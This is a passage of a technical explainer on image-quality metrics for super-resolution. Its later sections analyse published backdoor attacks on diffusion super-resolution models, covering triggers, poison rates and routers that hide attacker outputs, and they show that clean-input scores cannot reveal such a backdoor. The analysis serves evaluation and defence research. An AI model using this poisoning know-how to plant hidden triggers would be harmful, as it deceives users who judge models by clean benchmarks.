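
The fault can also lie with FID, through small samples, mismatched resizing or the bias of Inception features.

A model that swaps people's faces has an excellent FID but a poor PSNR. A better model could return faces that are just as realistic and much closer to the originals, so realism doesn't require a poor PSNR.

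### How to tell the causes apart

Suppose model A has a better FID than model B but a worse PSNR. The following checks start with the simplest explanations.

1. **Repeat the FID comparison.** Score both models on several random selections of the same test images, with the same resizing, and add KID and a DINOv2 distance. If A's lead comes and goes, or exists only for Inception features, there may be no gain in realism to explain.

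2. **Remove simple shifts.** For each output, subtract its average difference from the ground truth in each colour channel, and try moving the picture by up to a pixel. Treat both models alike and recompute PSNR. If the gap closes, a shift caused it. The correction uses the ground truth, so it serves only for diagnosis and shouldn't replace the reported score.

3. **Compare the loss with 3 decibels**, using PSNRs computed from the average squared error. The lowest possible MSE is no higher than B's, and a perfectly realistic method need have no more than twice that minimum. If A's MSE is more than twice B's, some of its loss was avoidable. On the enlarged faces in the SR3 study, the older method PULSE scored 16.88 decibels, 7 below the regression model. Its outputs, once shrunk, also differed from the inputs by about 60 times as much squared error, so PULSE had lost information that the input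 did contain. A loss below 3 decibels doesn't prove that the tradeoff is responsible, as the noisy input in the worked case shows.

4. **Average several outputs for the same input**, if the model uses random noise. The MSE of an average of K outputs is B₀ + V/K, where V is the variance between outputs and B₀ is the error they share. For an ideal posterior sampler, B₀ and V are equal, so averaging two outputs raises PSNR by 1.2 decibels, four by 2.0 and ten by 2.6.

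Two measurements are enough to separate V from B₀ in the fourth check. Suppose single outputs from A have an MSE of 0.0020, and averages of two have 0.0015. Then V/2 is 0.0005, so V and B₀ are both 0.0010. If B's MSE is also about 0.0010, random variation in the details explains all of A's extra error. If averaging also worsens the FID by blurring the pictures, the tradeoff is the likely cause. But if averaging two outputs lowers the MSE only to 0.0019, V is 0.0002 and B₀ is 0.0018, so most of the error is present in every output, as with a colour shift or a consistently wrong face.

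Researchers already average samples to adjust their results. *HazeMatching* reports that averaging more samples raises PSNR. *ResMatching* (2025), a super-resolution method for microscope images, shows single samples next to an approximate posterior mean. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) describes averaging as one way to control the balance between distortion and perception.

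Averaging doesn't help if a model always returns the same output for the same input, like the rescaled estimate y/√2. In that case, researchers can mix A's outputs with those of a regression model, as Freirich and colleagues did. If A is near the frontier, the mixture should have a better PSNR and a worse FID than A alone. If PSNR rises and FID stays the same or improves, A was less accurate than it could have been at the same level of realism.

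## Do the scores agree with people about super-resolved images?

People can judge an enlarged photograph by how good it looks or by whether it shows what the original showed. A number plate with crisp but wrong digits would look good but misrepresent the original. Researchers call such digits a hallucination, meaning plausible detail that the original lacks.

Studies usually use rank correlation to measure how well a score agrees with people. The correlation is 1 when the score ranks the images in the same order as people do, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. Below, a positive value always means agreement, even for scores where lower is better.

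### LPIPS and scores that need no original

Papers on super-resolution usually report LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) next to PSNR and SSIM. It dates from 2018 and compares an output with its original in five steps:

1. The program feeds both images to the same neural network, usually AlexNet or VGG, which learned to classify photographs.
2. It collects the network's features at five depths. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger patterns. Each position in a layer has a list of numbers, one per feature.
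3. It scales each list to length 1, so that only the relative strengths of the features count.
4. It subtracts the two lists at each position, squares the differences, and multiplies each square by a weight for that feature.
5. It adds up the results at each position, averages over the positions in each layer, and adds the layers together.

Suppose a layer has two features with weights 1 and 0.5, and their values at one position are (3, 4) in the original and (4, 3) in the output. Scaled to length 1, these become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Each feature differs by 0.2, which is 0.04 when squared, so the position contributes 1 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.06. If the output values were (6, 8) instead, the scaled values would match and the position would contribute nothing.

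The developers fitted the weights to people's choices. Viewers saw a patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and chose the one that looked closer to the original. The patches were only 64 pixels wide, too small to show whether a whole building or a line of text had changed.

No-reference scores are computed from the output image alone. NIQE measures how closely the image's pixel statistics resemble those of natural photographs. MUSIQ and MANIQA are networks trained to predict human quality ratings. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP to measure whether the image fits a description of a good photograph better than a description of a bad one.

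### Judgements of appearance

Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation*, showed people two versions of the same scene and asked which looked better. The versions of each of the 312 scenes were the original and the outputs of seven models, three of them diffusion models. At least 15 people judged each pair. They then computed the rank correlation between the scores and people's judgments within each scene and averaged it over scenes. They also tested the scores on three older collections of human ratings, BSD-SR, QADS and SRIQA-Bench.

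| Test set | Models | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSD-SR | Early methods | 0.945 | 0.949 | 0.901 |
| QADS | Early methods | 0.727 | 0.927 | 0.832 |
| SRIQA-Bench | 5 diffusion, 5 other | −0.346 | −0.282 | 0.466 |
| DIV2K | 3 diffusion, 4 other | −0.079 | −0.348 | 0.415 |
| Set5 and Set14 | 3 diffusion, 4 other | −0.204 | −0.321 | 0.282 |
| RealSR | 3 diffusion, 4 other | −0.116 | −0.220 | 0.008 |
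| DRealSR | 3 diffusion, 4 other | −0.355 | −0.354 | −0.141 |

PSNR and SSIM matched people's preferences well when the main faults were blur and lost detail, but on modern outputs they tend to give the higher score to the picture people like less. PSNR ranked people's favourite model first 19% of the time on DIV2K, 5% on RealSR and 1% on DRealSR, compared with about 14% for a random choice among the seven models. CLIP-IQA did better, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.64 on the last four test sets, but Su and colleagues show a case where it failed to detect that a model had changed the lettering.

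The results are less extreme for the DISRQAD ratings, which Kukuzei and colleagues collected by showing people only the output. PSNR's correlation with the ratings was 0.63 for outputs from four non-diffusion methods and 0.26 for outputs from ten diffusion methods. LPIPS fell from 0.76 to 0.30, and the median correlation across 51 scores fell from 0.65 to 0.27. No-reference scores also correlated less with the ratings on diffusion outputs, where MUSIQ fell from 0.61 to 0.27 and the best no-reference score reached only 0.43.

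PSNR's correlation is probably positive here because DISRQAD pools different scenes, enlargement factors and kinds of damage. Almost any model turns a badly damaged input into an inaccurate and unattractive output. This raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between two models given the same input.

Scores trained on human ratings can do much better. *VQualA 2025 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution Generated Content Quality Assessment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 21 people for 720 outputs of 15 methods and gave competing teams most of the ratings as training data. On 72 held-out outputs, the four finalists' scores had correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 with the human ratings. The winning score used only the enlarged image, so its result shows how well it predicts ratings of appearance, not how well it detects false detail. The test was also fairly easy, because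 enlargement factors from 2 to 8 produce large differences in quality and all 720 outputs came from 19 originals.

### Judgements of hallucination

In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge how faithful super-resolved images were to the originals. They shrank 90 photographs from 512×512 to 128×128 pixels and enlarged them again with six generative methods, producing 540 outputs. Each participant saw 54 outputs next to their originals and rated the hallucination in each from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). Hallucination included lost or altered content as well as added detail, but not differences in sharpness or noise alone. Each output received about 20 ratings.

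The last column of the table estimates how often a score would put two randomly chosen outputs in the same order as the ratings. Guessing would give 50%. The estimate is a rough conversion that assumes bell-shaped data.

| Score | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ | −0.008 | 50% |
| SSIM | 0.010 | 50% |
| DINO similarity | 0.081 | 53% |
| LPIPS | 0.083 | 53% |
| PSNR | 0.162 | 55% |
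| CLIP-IQA | 0.168 | 56% |
| CLIP image similarity | 0.282 | 59% |
| VHA | 0.618 | 72% |
| VHA+ | 0.659 | 74% |

VHA, the score that Ryou and colleagues propose, works by asking questions. A vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures) lists visible features of the original, such as objects, text, colours and textures, and writes a question and a short answer for each. It does the same for the output. The program then computes how strongly each image supports each answer:

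support = log p(answer | image, question) − log p(answer | question)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the answer, and each logarithm is averaged over the pieces of text in the answer. Subtracting the second term removes whatever can be predicted about the answer from the question alone.

Suppose a shop sign reads "BAKERY" in the original and "BARBER" in the output. When the question is "Which word is on the sign?", the answer "BAKERY" might have a support of 5 from the original and 1 from the output, a loss of 4. The answer "BARBER" might have a support of 4 from the output and 0.5 from the original, a difference of 3.5. The program ignores the first 0.5 of this difference, which leaves an unsupported addition of 3. VHA averages the losses over the original's questions and the unsupported additions over the output's questions, then adds the two averages. With only these two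 questions, the score would be 7.

On their own, questions about scenes, objects and text had a correlation of 0.54 with the ratings, while questions about colour, edges and texture had 0.20. This helps explain the low figures for PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, which follow the second group more closely. VHA's figure may be slightly too high, because its settings are among the best for this benchmark, but the other settings that Ryou and colleagues tried still gave at least 0.59.

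VHA takes about 101 seconds per image pair. VHA+ takes 17 milliseconds and compares embeddings from a DINO model trained further to predict VHA. Without that training, DINO similarity reached only 0.081, so nearly all of VHA+'s performance comes from the training.

The earlier *Hallucination Score* (Ren, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) had 11 people rate 276 outputs of three diffusion models, with the small input and the original shown alongside each output. GPT-4o received the same three images with written instructions and scored each output from 1 (significant hallucinations) to 5 (none). Its scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the average human rating and differed from that average about as much as individual raters' scores did.

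Ren and colleagues then used GPT-4o in place of people to score 12,000 outputs. Agreement with these scores was 0.25 for MSE, 0.22 for SSIM, 0.17 for LPIPS and −0.23 for MUSIQ. This is weaker evidence than human ratings because GPT-4o matches people only moderately well. The negative value for MUSIQ makes sense, since a model that adds sharp detail has more chances to get detail wrong. Plain bicubic enlargement, which only interpolates between pixels, scored 4.67 for hallucination but only 19.9 for MUSIQ, while the diffusion model SeeSR scored 2.99 and 68.7. Ren and colleagues instructed GPT-4o not to count blur or missing detail as hallucination, which favours bicubic enlargement more than Ryou and colleagues' definition would.

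The same problem arises in medicine, where a false detail could affect a diagnosis. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) applied FID, SSIM and a normalized pixel error to small regions of restored scans. None of the three distinguished regions with hallucinations, such as false plaques in enlarged CT images, from regions without them.

### Are the scores or the test sets at fault?

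A good score can correlate weakly with quality when the test images are all of similar quality. Suppose a score equals true quality plus random error and has a correlation of 0.80 with quality on a varied test set. On a set where quality varies only a third as much, the same score with the same amount of error has a correlation of about 0.41. If modern models all produce similarly good pictures, the correlation will be lower for every score.

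Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Su and colleagues give subtle differences between outputs as one reason the scores fail. In DISRQAD, PSNR's correlation for non-diffusion methods is 0.63 over all outputs but 0.47 when each enlargement factor is taken separately, so part of its apparent success comes from differences between easy and hard enlargements.

But a narrow range pushes correlations towards zero, not below it. The negative values for PSNR and SSIM on all four of Su and colleagues' own test sets suggest that both measures really do give smooth pictures higher scores, as the theory of the perception–distortion tradeoff predicts. On VHA-bench, VHA+ reached 0.659 on the same 540 outputs where PSNR reached 0.162, so those outputs differed enough for a suitable score to rank them. VHA+ was trained only on outputs of a seventh model, PiSA-SR, so its result wasn't just due to learning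 patterns specific to the six models in the test.

DISRQAD allows a rough estimate of how much the range of quality matters. After training on part of the dataset, Kukuzei and colleagues' own score reached a correlation of 0.89 on held-out non-diffusion outputs and 0.76 on held-out diffusion outputs. If a narrower range caused this whole drop, the same narrowing would lower PSNR's correlation from 0.63 to about 0.44, but the measured value was 0.26. By this estimate, range explains at most about half of PSNR's decline. The trained score's 0.76 is probably optimistic for diffusion models whose outputs were not in its training data.

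Poor originals can also make a test set misleading. LPIPS had a correlation of 0.415 on DIV2K but almost none on RealSR, which Su and colleagues attribute to RealSR's relatively low-quality originals. When a model's output looks better than the original, any paired score counts the improvement as an error.

Training a score on finer distinctions may not be enough either. For *Fine-grained Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration*, Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) paired restored images of the same scene, kept the pairs close in quality, and asked people which they preferred. Their score, FGResQ, correlated with the DISRQAD ratings at 0.59 on non-diffusion outputs and 0.01 on diffusion outputs. Their super-resolution images came mostly from older collections, and training on small differences in blur and ringing apparently doesn't carry over to invented texture.

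### Competitions with separate rankings

Organizers of super-resolution competitions have responded by ranking fidelity and appearance separately. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026*, report on 31 teams that enlarged the same 100 photographs by a factor of four. The restoration track ranks teams by PSNR alone. The perceptual track uses a sum of six automatic scores:

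(1 − LPIPS) + (1 − DISTS) + CLIP-IQA + MANIQA + MUSIQ/100 + (10 − NIQE)/10

DISTS is a paired score similar to LPIPS that is more tolerant of differences in texture. The last term can't fall below zero.

Very different models do well in the two tracks. The team ranked second for appearance came 25th for PSNR, at 25.61 decibels, and the team ranked fifth for appearance came last for PSNR, at 21.77. The SamsungAICamera team won both tracks, although it may have entered differently trained versions of its model.

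The perceptual ranking includes no human judgement, and four of its six terms are computed without the original image. The team APRIL-AIGC beat HONORAICamera on PSNR (28.24 against 25.70), LPIPS and DISTS, but finished 11th in this ranking, and HONORAICamera finished third. CLIP-IQA accounted for almost half of the gap between their total scores.

HONORAICamera added a training goal to raise its CLIP-IQA score. The team admitted that this could introduce false textures and that its pictures looked more natural without it. The two teams ranked above it had also trained on most or all of the six scores. A high rank on the perceptual track is therefore good evidence that a team's pictures score well on those six measures, but weaker evidence that people would like them.

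*The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (2026) uses the same six-part sum, combined with speed and without PSNR. Blau, Mechrez and colleagues (2018) did consult people in an older competition, *The 2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution*. They plotted each entry by its pixel error and a no-reference index, then had 35 people rate the appearance of the ten best entries and two existing methods. The better-looking entries had larger pixel errors.

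### What a difference in PSNR or SSIM tells a user

If generative model A scores half a decibel higher in PSNR than generative model B on the same photographs, A's outputs have about 11% less squared error. But Su and colleagues' results suggest that A's outputs are slightly more likely to look worse than B's than to look better. The higher score is also only weak evidence that A's outputs contain less invented detail.

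When Ren and colleagues trained SeeSR further to reduce its pixel error and raise its MUSIQ score, PSNR rose from 23.68 to 25.63 decibels and MUSIQ from 68.7 to 75.0, so its images seemed more accurate and better looking. But GPT-4o's hallucination score, where higher is better, fell from 2.99 to 1.61, close to the worst possible value. When they rewarded similarity of DINO features instead of low pixel error, PSNR fell to 23.02 and the hallucination score improved to 3.85.

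SSIM and LPIPS aren't enough to tell which model's images are better either. On the DRealSR photographs, SeeSR beat another generative model, VOSR, on PSNR (26.09 against 25.44), SSIM and LPIPS. But the two scores designed to detect hallucination, for which lower is better, ranked the models differently. VOSR did much better on VHA (0.75 against 1.14), while SeeSR did slightly better on VHA+ (0.93 against 0.98), so someone still has to look at the pictures.

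PSNR is more informative when the models are of different kinds. On RealSR, bicubic enlargement had a higher PSNR (25.48 against 21.52 to 23.86) and a better VHA score than all six generative models that Ryou and colleagues tested. Its images were blurry but contained no invented detail.

The correlation of 0.162 on VHA-bench also pools 90 scenes, some harder to enlarge than others, so it doesn't show exactly how well PSNR separates two models' versions of one scene. A user who needs to compare two versions can place both next to the original and check the parts that matter, such as faces, lettering or digits. If only looks matter, it is better to hide the models' names and ask several people which picture they prefer.

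## What do FID, PSNR and SSIM show about a backdoored super-resolution model on clean inputs?

*MixBridge* (Qin et al.) measures utility by comparing backdoored models with a clean one on the same enlarged faces. The FID, PSNR and SSIM scores do not always show the same damage.

### One network or several

All the models are diffusion bridges that enlarge CelebA faces from 32×32 to 128×128 pixels, but they differ in how many networks they contain:

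- The clean model is one network that learned only to enlarge faces.
- The single backdoored network learned to enlarge faces and also to return the attacker's images on triggered inputs.
- The combination has one network for enlarging faces and another for each backdoor. A further network, the router, computes a weight for each of them from the input, and the model adds up their weighted predictions at every denoising step.

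One version of the combination gives nearly all the weight to the network that learned the task at hand, while the other weights the networks nearly equally.

Qin and colleagues tested models with one, two and three backdoors. The targets were pictures of another person and two kinds of pornographic image. The table gives some of the scores on clean inputs. The rows with one backdoor use the other person's face as the target. The last column converts the difference in PSNR from the clean model into squared error.

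| Model | Backdoors | FID | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 0 | 72.59 | 27.55 | 0.817 | – |
| Single network | 1 | 132.83 | 25.64 | 0.711 | 55% |
| Single network | 3 | 161.35 | 24.98 | 0.662 | 81% |
| Combination, uneven weights | 1 | 41.48 | 27.46 | 0.834 | 2% |
| Combination, uneven weights | 3 | 71.84 | 25.68 | 0.823 | 54% |
| Combination, equal weights | 1 | 60.65 | 26.43 | 0.822 | 29% |
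| Combination, equal weights | 3 | 85.88 | 24.36 | 0.704 | 108% |

The single network scores much worse than the clean one on all three measures, even with one backdoor. The combination with three backdoors and uneven weights is harder to interpret because its FID is almost the same as the clean network's and its SSIM is slightly better, but its PSNR is 1.87 decibels lower.

### Why FID matches the clean model while PSNR falls

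The added backdoors made both scores worse, even though the combination's FID ended up equal to the clean network's. With one backdoor, the combination had a far better FID than the clean network and nearly the same PSNR. With three, its FID was 30 points higher than with one, which erased that advantage, and its PSNR was 1.78 decibels lower.

Qin and colleagues attribute that advantage to greater capacity. Each network has 105.2 million parameters, so a combination with one backdoor has at least twice as many as the clean model. But the extra parameters probably contribute little to clean outputs when the weights are uneven. If the router gives the face-enlarging network a weight close to 1, nearly all of the output comes from that network, which is the same size as the clean model.

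Extra training is a more likely explanation. Each network in the combination first trained alone for 2,500 rounds of 256 image pairs, or 640,000 pairs. The whole combination then trained for another 1,000 rounds, divided equally among its tasks. With one backdoor, 500 of those rounds use clean images, which adds 128,000 clean pairs. Qin and colleagues do not say how long they trained the clean model, but if it had only the first 2,500 rounds, it did not get this extra training. Training it for another 500 rounds and scoring it again would test the explanation.

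*GoodDiffusion* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a clean model of the same design on larger CelebA inputs, which it enlarged from 64×64 to 256×256 pixels. The model had an FID of 22.05, and another kind of diffusion bridge reached 7.88. These values are not directly comparable with 72.59 because the larger inputs contain more detail, but they suggest that the clean model in *MixBridge* had room to improve.

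A weak baseline explains the matching FIDs but not the lower PSNR. SSIM rose from 0.817 to 0.823, so the combination probably did not return convincing faces with the wrong features. FID would not detect that error, but SSIM should have fallen along with PSNR.

A shift in brightness or colour fits the three scores better. The PSNRs correspond to MSEs of about 0.00176 for the clean model and 0.00270 for the backdoored one. If the clean model's errors average zero, adding 0.031 to every pixel would raise the MSE by that much. On a mid-grey patch, the same shift would lower SSIM by only 0.002. Recomputing PSNR after matching each output's average colour to that of the original image would test this explanation.

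Alternatively, a few clean inputs may have returned the backdoor target, which would matter more for safety. Suppose a wrong face has an MSE of 0.08, or a typical error of 0.28 per pixel. If 1.2% of clean inputs returned such a face, the average squared error would rise by about 54%, while SSIM would fall by less than 0.01. This explanation works only if the researchers averaged the squared errors before converting them to decibels. If they averaged the PSNRs, about 11% of the outputs would have to be wrong, and SSIM would drop noticeably.

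Counting such failures would answer the question, and *GoodDiffusion* does this for a similar problem. Its models restore an image only if the input carries an authorized signature, and otherwise return a warning picture. In super-resolution, they returned the warning by mistake for at most 0.25% of authorized inputs. *MixBridge* does not report such a count for its clean inputs.

The perception–distortion tradeoff probably did not cause the lower PSNR, because FID was only slightly better than the clean network's and much worse than for the combination with one backdoor.

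The tradeoff seems to fit a different pair of models, the equal-weight combination and the single network. With three backdoors, the combination has about half the single network's FID, but its PSNR is 0.6 decibels lower. The combination also has lower FID and lower PSNR for all three pairs of backdoors. But in a separate experiment, Qin and colleagues trained models with triggers of five different sizes, and the combination beat the single network on both scores every time.

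### Do the scores repeat?

The main experiment uses one of those five sizes, 32×32 pixels, so the paper gives two sets of scores for nominally the same models. An experiment with different poison rates also repeats the combination with one backdoor.

| Model | Backdoors | FID | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 3 | 161.35; 174.57 | 24.98; 23.77 | 0.662; 0.594 |
| Combination, uneven weights | 3 | 71.84; 74.67 | 25.68; 25.01 | 0.823; 0.746 |
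| Combination, equal weights | 3 | 85.88; 92.00 | 24.36; 25.43 | 0.704; 0.743 |
| Combination, probably uneven weights | 1 | 41.48; 43.96 | 27.46; 25.93 | 0.834; 0.774 |

The paired FIDs differ by 4% to 8%, the PSNRs by 0.7 to 1.5 decibels, and the SSIMs by 0.04 to 0.08. In the third row, FID got worse while PSNR and SSIM improved. The comparison in the last row is less certain because the paper does not specify which weighting the second model used. That model's FID is much closer to that of the version with uneven weights.

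A change of 1.5 decibels between two versions of the same experiment is nearly as large as the 1.87-decibel loss to be explained. The results for other trigger sizes give more reason to doubt that loss. Clean inputs contain no trigger, so trigger size should hardly affect their scores, and the five models with different sizes are nearly repeats of one another. With the main experiment, there are six sets of scores for the combination with three backdoors and uneven weights. FID stays between 71.8 and 75.2 in all six. PSNR is 25.0 and 25.7 in the two sets with the 32-pixel trigger, but 27.1 to 27.4 with the other four sizes, close to the clean network's 27.55.

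The 32-pixel trigger may harm clean outputs, but it is unclear why 16- and 48-pixel triggers would not do the same. The large drop in PSNR at an unchanged FID may instead be peculiar to two training runs. Qin and colleagues report no error bars, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

These differences are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test images. Most of the paper's success rates are multiples of 1/1,600, so the tests probably used about 1,600 images. If PSNR varies by 3 decibels from image to image, the average over 1,600 images has a standard error of 3/√1,600, or 0.075 decibels. FID is also fairly repeatable at a fixed sample size. When Nishankar and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of brain scans, FID varied by 9.0% with 25 scans per sample and by 3.6% with 100.

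Retraining a model changes its FID more than drawing new images from it does. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same image generator 25 times with different random seeds and drew ten sets of images from each version. The standard deviation of FID was about 0.4% across image sets from one version and about 1.3% across retrained versions. They recommend treating an FID gap below 1.3% as inconclusive.

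By that standard, two separately trained models should rarely differ by more than about 4%, so the 8% gap between the two single networks is large. However, the generators in *The FID Lottery* trained for 400,000 steps and the networks in *MixBridge* for only a few thousand, so chance may affect the *MixBridge* results more. The two experiments may also have used different measurement software.

There may also be a copying error. The single networks with 48-pixel and 64-pixel triggers have the same FID (178.03) and SSIM (0.681), but their PSNRs are 23.97 and 22.75 dB. Two different networks are unlikely to match to two decimal places on FID while differing by more than a decibel on PSNR.

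The small test set can also inflate FID, even if repeated scores agree. Chen and colleagues show that the random error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) for d features and n images, so it can be much smaller than the upward bias.

The size of the excess is hard to predict here because Qin and colleagues use the originals of the same faces as the reference set, so a perfect restoration would score zero however few images they used. The paper's FID values are therefore useful for comparing its own models with each other, but not with models elsewhere.

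Some of the differences are too large for these problems to explain. The three single networks with one backdoor had FIDs of 133 to 136, while the three corresponding combinations with uneven weights had FIDs of 41 to 42. That gap is about 90 points, and the largest gap between repeats is 13. PSNR and SSIM also show the damage to the single network. But *MixBridge* does not provide good evidence for a one-decibel difference in PSNR between two of its models.

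### Inpainting and copied pixels

Qin and colleagues also tested inpainting, in which a model fills in missing parts of a picture. They hid 20% to 30% of each ImageNet photograph and left the rest for the model to copy.

| Model | Backdoors | FID | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 0 | 14.13 | 25.21 | 0.872 |
| Combination, uneven weights | 1 | 14.06 | 25.12 | 0.871 |
| Combination, uneven weights | 3 | 18.73 | 24.93 | 0.870 |
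| Single network | 3 | 29.62 | 22.92 | 0.844 |

The combination's PSNR and SSIM barely change, even with three backdoors. However, copying makes the overall SSIM less sensitive to changes in the missing area. If that area takes up a quarter of the picture and SSIM is 1 everywhere else, an overall SSIM of 0.872 means about 0.49 inside the missing area, and 0.844 means about 0.38. The overall SSIM therefore falls by only 0.03 when SSIM in the part the network generated falls by 0.11.

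Exact copying divides every model's squared error by the same factor, so the differences in PSNR between models stay the same in decibels. The combination's loss of 0.28 decibels really is small, about 7% more squared error, but the single network's loss of 2.29 decibels is not. FID rose by a third for the combination with three backdoors and doubled for the single network.

The combination had no FID advantage over the clean network this time. Qin and colleagues explain that a model that can copy most of the picture is hard to beat. The inpainting networks were also larger, with 552.8 million parameters each, and were already pretrained on ImageNet. A pretrained clean network would benefit less from 1,000 extra rounds, which supports the view that the clean face model needed more training.

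### Clean scores at different poison rates

For the combination with one backdoor, Qin and colleagues varied the share of training examples that carried the trigger.

| Poison rate | FID | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.40 | 26.46 | 0.776 |
| 30% | 43.64 | 26.44 | 0.774 |
| 50% | 43.96 | 25.93 | 0.774 |
| 70% | 49.03 | 25.20 | 0.766 |
| 90% | 109.77 | 24.99 | 0.718 |

All three scores get worse as the poison rate rises, but not at the same pace. Between 10% and 50%, FID increases by only 1.3%, which Dufour and colleagues would treat as inconclusive. Between 70% and 90%, FID more than doubles, the sharpest change in the table, while PSNR falls by just 0.21 decibels.

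The extra-training explanation does not account for all of these results. At a poison rate of 90%, which leaves few clean examples, the combination had a much worse FID than the clean network. Joint training can therefore improve or damage the face-enlarging network, depending on the mix of examples.

### Small losses in *BadSR*

*BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors in five super-resolution networks that enlarge photographs by a factor of four. Unlike the models in *MixBridge*, these are not diffusion models. The table compares clean and backdoored versions of these networks on clean photographs from the DIV2K collection. Its last column comes from a separate test on CIFAR-10, in which an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-50, classified the enlarged pictures.

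| Network | PSNR (dB), clean → backdoored | SSIM, clean → backdoored | Classifier accuracy (%), clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 29.25 → 29.07 | 0.8261 → 0.8213 | 91.23 → 89.44 |
| RCAN | 29.51 → 29.45 | 0.8295 → 0.8279 | 89.50 → 86.90 |
| ESRGAN | 28.66 → 28.61 | 0.8152 → 0.8137 | 88.62 → 84.55 |
| SwinIR | 30.05 → 29.98 | 0.8621 → 0.8608 | 90.03 → 87.92 |
| LIIF | 29.02 → 28.85 | 0.8216 → 0.8122 | 89.81 → 87.25 |

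Across these photographs and two smaller test sets, Set5 and Set14, PSNR fell by 0.05 to 0.19 decibels. Squared error therefore rose by 1% to 4%, which nobody would notice by eye. The drop depends on the trigger, however, and reached 1.39 decibels with some of the older triggers that Guo and colleagues tried for comparison.

The losses are so small that variation between training runs could hide or exaggerate them. In a later experiment on DIV2K, an LIIF network with a poison rate of 5% had an SSIM of 0.8534, compared with 0.8216 for the clean network. A backdoor is unlikely to have improved the network that much, and the difference is more than three times the largest SSIM loss in the main comparison. But PSNR and SSIM fell for all five networks on all three test sets, so there probably is a slight real loss.

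The classifier results suggest that the loss matters more than one would expect from PSNR. ESRGAN had the smallest drop in PSNR in the table, 0.05 decibels, but the largest drop in classifier accuracy, 4.07 percentage points. The classifier made about 36% more mistakes on pictures from the backdoored version. Two other classifiers also did worse with every backdoored network, and object detectors lost 1.4 to 2.1 points.

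These tests used different images from the PSNR tests, and Guo and colleagues did not repeat the training to estimate how much the results vary by chance. Still, a classifier may depend on details that contribute little to the squared error, so anyone who uses enlarged images for another task should measure performance on that task directly.

*BadSR* does not report FID, and stable PSNR and SSIM do not guarantee a stable FID. After DBIM, one of the diffusion bridges in *GoodDiffusion*, was trained to recognize signatures, its PSNR on authorized inputs fell only from 32.95 to 32.67 decibels and its SSIM from 0.9125 to 0.9121, but its FID rose from 7.88 to 13.91.

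### Clean scores and safety

If FID, PSNR and SSIM all stay the same on clean inputs, the model's outputs on those inputs have roughly the same average quality as before. This does not show that the model is safe, because none of the test inputs activates the backdoor.

In the experiment with different poison rates, the model trained with 10% triggered examples had the best clean scores, and its backdoor still worked on about 98% of triggered inputs by the paper's own test. Qin and colleagues took this as a sign that an attacker can achieve both utility and specificity.

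More images or a better score would not solve the problem. Suppose the router in a combination gives the face-enlarging network a weight of 1 on every clean input and sends every triggered input to a different network. The outputs from clean inputs would then be identical to those of the face-enlarging network alone, so no measure computed from them could reveal the other network.

Poor clean scores do not prove that a model has a backdoor either. The single backdoored networks in *MixBridge* had high FIDs, but short training, a small test set or mismatched resizing can also raise FID. A sudden drop in quality between two versions of a model is a reason to investigate, but the scores do not identify the cause.

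A user who relied on FID could choose a backdoored model over a clean one. The clean face model has an FID of 72.59, while the combination with one backdoor has a lower, and therefore better, FID of 41.48 and almost the same PSNR.

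## How closely does a triggered output match the attacker's image?

When the attacker's target is a single fixed image, MSE, PSNR and SSIM are better measures of triggered outputs than of super-resolution results, because only one output is correct.

### Copies and failures

Chou and colleagues set the pattern that later papers follow. They reported the average MSE between 10,000 triggered outputs and the target, the SSIM with the target, and FID for clean outputs. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at a poison rate of 5% for two targets, a hat and a box in one corner. They trained some models from scratch for 400 rounds and fine-tuned others from a published clean model for 50 rounds.

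| Training | Target | Target MSE | Target SSIM | Clean FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Box | 0.00005 | 0.999 | 18.06 |
| From scratch | Hat | 0.000003 | 1.000 | 18.01 |
| Fine-tuned | Box | 0.053 | 0.420 | 9.92 |
| Fine-tuned | Hat | 0.158 | 0.312 | 8.53 |

The models trained from scratch reproduced the target almost perfectly, and the fine-tuned ones did not. The fine-tuned models had better FID scores, lower even than the published model's 14.83, but FID uses only clean outputs, so it doesn't measure how well a model reproduces the target. In another fine-tuning test, SSIM with the target stayed at 0.998 as the poison rate rose from 20% to 90%, while FID rose from 11.36 to 52.92.

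An average SSIM of 0.42 could mean that every output looks a little like the target, or that some outputs are copies and the rest are failures. The MSEs help distinguish these cases. A model without a backdoor has an MSE of 0.106 to the box, 0.241 to the hat and 0.338 to a third target, a shoe. If a share p of the outputs are exact copies and the rest resemble that model's outputs, the average MSE falls to (1 − p) times these values, and the average SSIM rises to about p. For the fine-tuned models, the share of copies estimated from MSE is 50% for the box, 34% for the hat and 70% for the shoe. The estimates from SSIM are 42%, 31% and 63%. The two sets of estimates are close enough to suggest a mixture of copies and failures, although partial copies could produce similar averages.

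MSEs for different targets are hard to compare. The model reproduced the shoe more reliably than the box, but the box had a lower MSE (0.053 against 0.102) because its MSE started lower.

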